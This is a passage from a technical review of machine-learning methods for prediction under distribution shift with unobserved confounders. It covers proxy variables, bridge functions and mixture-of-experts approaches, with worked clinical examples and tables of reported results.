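With test results from 1,000 new patients, the estimate of π has a standard error of about four percentage points. A test with two outcomes can determine only one unknown share, so three age groups would require a test with at least three possible results. The calculation also relies on P(X | U) staying fixed. If the new laboratory's machine read slightly high, so that 60% of results were raised, the estimated share of older patients would be 100%.

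Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, use a formula that requires no data from the target:

adjusted P(y | x) = Σᵤ p(y | x, u) · p(u)

An ordinary predictor in effect weights the groups by p(u | x), their shares among cases with input x. The adjusted predictor uses the same weights p(u) for every input, so it ignores any information x carries about U. In Table B, the adjusted predictor gives a 75% chance of illness after a raised result and a 37.5% chance after a normal one. These figures are wrong at both clinics and lead to the same decisions as the old rule.

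The formula suits a different change, which Landeiro and Culotta call confounding shift. P(Y | U) changes, while P(U) and P(Y) stay the same in their controlled tests. Their example is predicting from people's posts whether they smoke, with training data in which 90% of women and 50% of men smoke. An ordinary classifier learns to treat words that women use more often as signs of smoking. Suppose half the users are women, and someone's posts hint at gender but contain no other evidence about smoking. The adjusted prediction is 70% whichever gender the words suggest. If only 10% of women in the target population smoke, 70% is far too high for them, but words associated with gender no longer affect who ranks as a likely smoker.

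Landeiro and Culotta fit p(y | x, u) by logistic regression, adding two inputs for the confounder U to the thousands of word inputs. Because the regression penalises large weights, the inputs for U take over some of the weight that gendered words would otherwise get. Coding U as 10 instead of 1 strengthens this effect, since a smaller weight on U then has the same influence.

Landeiro and Culotta tested this adjustment on 6,000 Twitter users, predicting whether each lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder U. Under the largest shifts, the stronger adjustment was about 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression. With no shift, it was about two points less accurate. Discarding cases until every combination of city and gender was equally common worked about as well. On film reviews, where U was whether the film was a horror film, discarding cases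 did about ten points worse than the other methods because so few reviews remained. They first described the adjustment in 2016 in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, where it raised accuracy from 60% to 81% in one setting.

A change of government in Canada provided a natural test. The task was to predict a politician's party from speeches, with U indicating whether the party was in power. The Liberals governed in the earlier parliament and the Conservatives in the later one. Records from the earlier parliament alone therefore aren't enough to separate the language of Liberals from the language of government. With five examples from the later parliament added, balancing by discarding cases was 5 to 15 points ahead of the other methods, and the adjustment overtook it only at 58 examples.

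Landeiro and Culotta also found that adjusting for some variables lowered accuracy, so adjusting for every recorded variable is not a safe default. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) found that, on clinical notes from several institutions, the benefit of adjustment depended on how the model represented the text and on which institution's share of positive cases rose. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) extends the method to training data that lacks U by predicting U with a separate classifier.

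### Why a hidden U requires extra variables

Training a classifier for U requires examples of U. Kusner and colleagues point out that if there are none, nobody can recover the target's P(Y | X) from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs without further assumptions. As in Table B without recorded ages, the source data can't show whether hidden groups with the same test result differ in their chances of illness.

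Two kinds of extra variable can settle the matter. A proxy W carries imperfect information about U, as the district where a patient lives does about income. A concept C is a summary through which the inputs affect the label. If X is a patient's raw health record, C might be a doctor's note on the presence and spread of an infection. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues allow U to affect all four other variables, but make two assumptions about independence:

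W ⫫ (X, C, Y) | U

Y ⫫ X | (U, C)

Once income is known, the district must not help predict the patient's record, the doctor's note or the disease. Once income and the note are known, the rest of the record must not help predict the disease. A note that left out something relevant in the record would violate this second condition.

### Recovering the hidden groups

The method of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues requires all four observed variables in the source but only X in the target. An example shows how it finds groups that nobody recorded. In this example, the doctor has noted a suspected infection for every patient. Half of the patients are poorer and half are better off, and the true figures are as follows.

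| Hidden group | Raised result | Lives in the east district | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Better-off | 20% | 30% | 20% |

1. **Arrange the observed shares in two matrices.** In A, the entries other than 1 are the shares of patients who live in the east (0.50), have a raised result (0.40) or both (0.24). B contains the corresponding shares for patients who are also ill, starting with the share who are ill at all (0.50).

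   A = [1, 0.50; 0.40, 0.24]

   B = [0.50, 0.31; 0.26, 0.174]

2. **Decompose A⁻¹B.** This matrix has two eigenvalues, 0.2 and 0.8, which are the illness rates of the two hidden groups. The matching left eigenvectors, scaled to start with 1, are (1, 0.3) and (1, 0.7), and their second entries are the shares of each group who live in the east. This works because A and B are sums over the same groups, except that B multiplies each group by its illness rate. Multiplying by A⁻¹ cancels everything else.

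3. **Find the mix of groups at each test result.** Of the patients with a raised result, 0.24/0.40 = 60% live in the east, so 75% of them must be poorer, because 0.75 · 70% + 0.25 · 30% = 60%.

4. **Estimate q(u)/p(u) from the target's test results,** in the same way as for the share of older patients above.

5. **Find the illness rate for each result in each group.** Among patients with a given result, those in the east and those elsewhere are different mixtures of the two groups. Their illness rates give two equations for the two unknown rates.

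6. **Combine the pieces with the mixture formula.**

The algorithm can't tell which group is the poorer one. This doesn't matter, because the mixture formula adds up both.

The decomposition is sensitive to sampling error. Raising the last entry of B from 0.174 to 0.184 would change the estimated illness rates from 20% and 80% to 30% and 95%. The method also requires that U have no more categories than X or W, that the groups' illness rates differ for a given note, and that every group in the target occur in the source.

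Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested it on simulated data with 10,000 cases, in which one hidden group made up 10% of the source and 90% of the target. With inputs sorted into two categories, the typical error in the label probabilities fell from 0.194 to 0.056.

For continuous inputs, they trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses data and reconstructs it) whose internal structure matched the causal graph. The table gives the area under the curve.

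| Method | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.956 | 0.686 |
| Covariate-shift weights | 0.911 | 0.327 |
| Label-shift weights | 0.956 | 0.685 |
| Autoencoder without the causal structure | 0.955 | 0.673 |
| Autoencoder with the causal structure | 0.943 | 0.813 |
| Adjustment using the true U in the source | 0.784 | 0.917 |
| Network trained on labelled target data | 0.761 | 0.919 |

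With the noisiest of the three proxies tested, knowing U in the source improved predictions almost as much as having labels from the target. Nearly half of that improvement was lost when U had to be inferred, and the autoencoder helped only when its structure matched the graph. With the same proxy, a continuous-data version of the matrix method did worse than the ordinary network.

### Predicting without finding the groups

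Since the final prediction averages over the groups, a developer may not have to find them at all. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, instead look for a "bridge function" h that links the proxy directly to the label:

E[Y | c, x] = Σ_w h(w, c) · p(w | c, x)

In the example, 60% of patients with a raised result live in the east and 65% are ill. Of those with a normal result, 43.3% live in the east and 40% are ill. The straight line through these two points is

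chance of illness = 1.5 · (share living in the east) − 0.25

The bridge function is therefore 1.25 for a patient in the east and −0.25 for anyone else. The average of these values across patients gives the correct illness rate for every mix of the hidden groups, although neither value is a probability for an individual. If 62% of patients in the target with a certain result and the same note lived in the east, their predicted chance of illness would be 68%. Calculating from the hidden groups gives the same answer, because 80% of those patients must be poorer and 0.8 · 80% + 0.2 · 20% = 68%.

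Finding the line requires the share of patients living in the east to vary with their test result. Otherwise, there would be only one point to draw it through. The general requirement, called completeness, is that any difference that depends on U must show up somewhere as the inputs and concepts vary.

When C is available, Tsai and colleagues' method doesn't require U to fall into a limited number of groups. But it needs W and C for a sample of unlabelled target cases, whereas the matrix method needs only X. A new patient's prediction still uses only X. In simulations, the method's accuracy stayed nearly constant as the hidden group grew from 10% to 90% of the population.

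Another version of the method replaces C with several labelled sources in which U has different distributions. This version requires that U have no more groups than there are sources. If U is continuous, no finite number of sources is enough in general, because the label can depend on a pattern in U that averages out in every source but not in the target. On three simulated tasks with three sources each, this version's areas under the curve were 0.885, 0.932 and 0.857. The best competing methods scored 0.806, 0.916 and 0.848, and networks trained on the target scored 0.943, 0.943 and 0.888.

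A test on real chest X-rays gave mixed results. The models had to predict whether a radiologist had found nothing abnormal. Tsai and colleagues resampled the images to change the association between this label and the patient's sex, and used age as the proxy. The version with a concept recovered much of the lost performance. But the concept was a numerical summary of the radiologist's report, and the label came from the same report, so few real problems will have such a good mediator. The version with several sources barely beat a model trained on the pooled sources, and didn't beat simpler models of its own type that ignored the target. Tsai and colleagues suggest that two sources may have been too few or too similar.

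### One proxy and a mixture of experts

*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does not need a concept. It uses either a single proxy or several sources, only one of which needs labels. U must have a limited number of groups. The proxy must be independent of X given U, and its distributions in the different groups must be linearly independent, so that no group's proxy distribution is a mixture of the others.

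They replace the missing concept with a condition on the inputs. For every group, some input must identify it with a probability of at least η, where η is above one half. The error in the estimated group probabilities is then at most of the order of

(1 − η) / (2η − 1)

This ratio is about 0.06 when η is 0.95, but 2 when η is 0.6, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 1 as the number of informative inputs grows. The argument is sound, but it also makes the method partly unnecessary. With enough such inputs, the group can be identified in nearly every case, and a change in the mix then hardly affects the label probabilities.

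Training has two stages. A network first learns to predict the proxy from X through a small set of hidden groups, which gives an estimate of p(u | x). Then a separate "expert" for each group learns p(y | x, u), and the model averages the experts' predictions, weighted by p(u | x). In Table B, the experts for younger and older patients would predict 5% and 70% after a normal result. In the source population, the expert for younger patients gets twice the weight of the other, so the model predicts 26.7%. At the new clinic, the model keeps the same experts but estimates the new age mix from unlabelled test results. This raises the weight of the expert for older patients from 33% to 82%, and the prediction to 58.2%.

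On simulated data with three groups, the method predicted 89.6% of target cases correctly when it had a proxy and 81.1% when it had several sources. No competing method exceeded 52.3%. Prashant and colleagues also tested the method on five tasks using American census data. In the three tasks with a proxy, one hidden group made up 5% of the source and 95% of the target. In the other two, the mix of states changed.

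| Task | Hidden variable | Extra information | Ordinary training | Best competing method | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Disability | Insurance, living independently | 67.0% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
| Public health cover | Age | Artificial proxy | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Long commute | State | Artificial proxy | 55.2% | 56.2% | 65.8% |
| Income | State | Several sources | 80.5% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
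| Same address as last year | State | Several sources | 75.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |

The method's largest gain, on commuting, depended on a proxy that the researchers made themselves. With a real proxy, the method beat its closest competitor by less than a point. The comparison with Tsai and colleagues' method isn't informative, because that method needs two kinds of extra information and received random noise in place of the missing one.

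### Proxies that can't tell groups apart

Real proxies may give the same reading for different values of U. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, give the example of an inspector whose crude ratings don't distinguish between some drone manufacturers. They put values of U in the same class if they produce the same distribution of the proxy. Instead of full completeness, they require that the sources mix these classes in sufficiently different proportions, which takes at least as many sources as classes.

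Under this condition, every bridge function that fits the sources gives the same prediction for the target, but that prediction can still be wrong. Suppose unemployed and low-paid patients form one class because they live in the same districts and have the same test results, but 80% of the unemployed are ill and 20% of the low-paid. If the two groups are equally common in every source, a patient in the class has a 50% chance of being ill. If the unemployed make up 90% of the class in the target, the chance is 74%, even though the proxy and the inputs haven't changed. Rahiminasab and colleagues add a "compatibility" condition meant to ensure that differences relevant to the label show up between classes, but as stated it constrains only the sources.

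In practice, their method also uses a few labelled target cases, which could correct such an error. It collects proxies for the cases where its prediction of the proxy is least certain. The table gives the mean squared error under the strongest of five degrees of shift.

| Data | Few target labels only | Tsai and colleagues | Rahiminasab and colleagues | All target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, continuous proxy | 0.728 | 1.093 | 0.402 | 0.197 |
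| Simulated, discrete proxy | 0.279 | 0.411 | 0.222 | 0.110 |
| Images of rotated shapes | 1.256 | 1.071 | 0.946 | 0.449 |
| Infant health | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| Census | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

On the discrete proxy, Prashant and colleagues' mixture of experts had an error of 0.473, worse than using the few target labels alone. Under the mildest shift, the advantage was small or absent, and on the continuous proxy the few labels alone did slightly better (0.073 against 0.080). Even in the infant health and census experiments, the researchers took only the inputs from real records and generated U, the proxy and the label from formulas. The results therefore show that the method works when the data fit its assumptions fairly well.

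### Fine-tuning language models

Text rarely comes with a proxy or a concept. In *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to do without either, using only labelled text from one source. In their setting, P(U) stays fixed but U's effect on the text changes. They try to estimate the same average as Landeiro and Culotta, Σᵤ p(y | x, u) · p(u), but with U hidden. The data don't determine that average without further structural assumptions.

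The method gets the structure by comparing two copies of a language model, one only pretrained and one also fine-tuned on the task. It assumes that what the copies' representations of a text have in common is the text's stable content. A separate small network summarises low-level cues from the individual words. To make a prediction, the method combines the text's stable content with the cues of 20 other randomly chosen texts and averages the results, so the text's own cues have little influence.

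Yu and colleagues tested this by training BERT on product and business reviews with added words that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The added words were either common ones such as "and" or the name of the website the review supposedly came from. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for a target in which the words agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

| Added words | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weight averaging | Causal fine-tuning |
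|---|---|---|---|
| Common words, Yelp | 49.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Common words, Amazon | 49.3 | 59.8 | 56.4 |
| Website names | 37.8 | 47.4 | 49.2 |

Weight averaging takes the mean of a network's weights at several points in training and makes no causal assumptions. It did better than causal fine-tuning in two of the three comparisons. When Yu and colleagues made the added common words four or eight times as intense, causal fine-tuning scored higher, by about one point and less than a tenth of a point respectively. Positive and negative reviews were equally common, so guessing would score about 50. With website names, causal fine-tuning only brought the model back to that level.

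Parts of the explanation do hold up. With two identical copies of the model, the score for website names fell to 37.2, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. With cues from the text itself instead of from other texts, the score fell to 15.1. The method's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning also disappeared once there was enough training data.

If the training data record U, a developer can try to remove its influence directly. *When Prompts Interact* (Sheng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this with soft prompts, which are lists of trainable numbers placed before the text while the language model stays fixed. The researchers train one prompt to predict the label and another to predict U, then combine the two to cancel the influence of U, aiming for predictions independent of U given Y. In their hybrid version, they start training for U from the finished label prompt and use a linear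 approximation of the model, which is meant to disturb the main task less.

The experiments used GPT-2 on five sets of texts. In the training data, positive labels were five times as common in one group as in the other, and in the target data the ratio was reversed. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing would score about 0.5. Each cell has two figures, one for each choice of which group had more positive labels in training.

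| Task | Plain prompt arithmetic | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | 0.86 / 0.58 | 0.92 / 0.65 |
| Death, from hospital notes | 0.41 / 0.45 | 0.44 / 0.51 |
| Hate speech | 0.45 / 0.50 | 0.66 / 0.53 |
| Online comments | 0.53 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.98 |

The hybrid was better in every case, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the direction of the association. For hate speech, the gain was 20 points in one direction and 4 in the other. In the direction where the hybrid helped less, a version that used the linear approximation for both prompts beat it on the first three tasks. Predictions of death were no better than guessing, and they were also poor with every method Tan and colleagues tried.

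The hybrid's advantage also shrank in a larger model. On two of the tasks, it raised the average score across many degrees of shift from 0.81 to 0.85 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. With 8 billion parameters, both versions scored 0.91. The better model seems to have made the refinement unnecessary, though nobody has tested even larger models.

### Untestable assumptions and unseen groups

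Every proxy method depends on how the proxy relates to an unobserved variable. In the example with the bridge function, 70% of poorer patients and 30% of better-off ones live in the east. Suppose the new town is less segregated and the shares are 60% and 40%. If 80% of patients with a certain result are poorer, 56% of all patients with that result live in the east. The line then predicts a 59% chance of illness, but the true chance is 68%. The prediction would also be wrong if polluted air in the east district caused the disease, because the district would then affect the label directly.

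Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are usually untestable because U is hidden. A developer can still measure how many independent ways the proxy's distribution varies between populations, as Rahiminasab and colleagues do, which can show that there is too little variation to work with. With several labelled sources, a developer can also leave one out and test how well the method predicts it. But a proxy can pass both checks and still relate to U differently in the target.

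None of these methods can learn about a group that the source never contained. They all need q(u)/p(u) to exist, or make an equivalent assumption, and they don't detect when it fails. Suppose half of the new clinic's patients in Table B are older and the other half are children, whom the original clinic never treated. If 60% of the children have a raised result, the same rate as the older patients, then 60% of all patients do. The calculation at the start of this section would then give a share of older patients of 100%, and a chance of illness of 90% after a raised result and 70% after a normal one. If only 10% of the children are ill, whatever their result, the true figures are 50% and 40%.

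A few diagnoses from the new clinic would reveal the mistake, because the adapted model predicts illness in about 70 of every 100 patients with a normal result, while the doctors would find it in about 40. Yu and colleagues likewise warn that causal assumptions cannot replace data collected from the target when the stakes are high.
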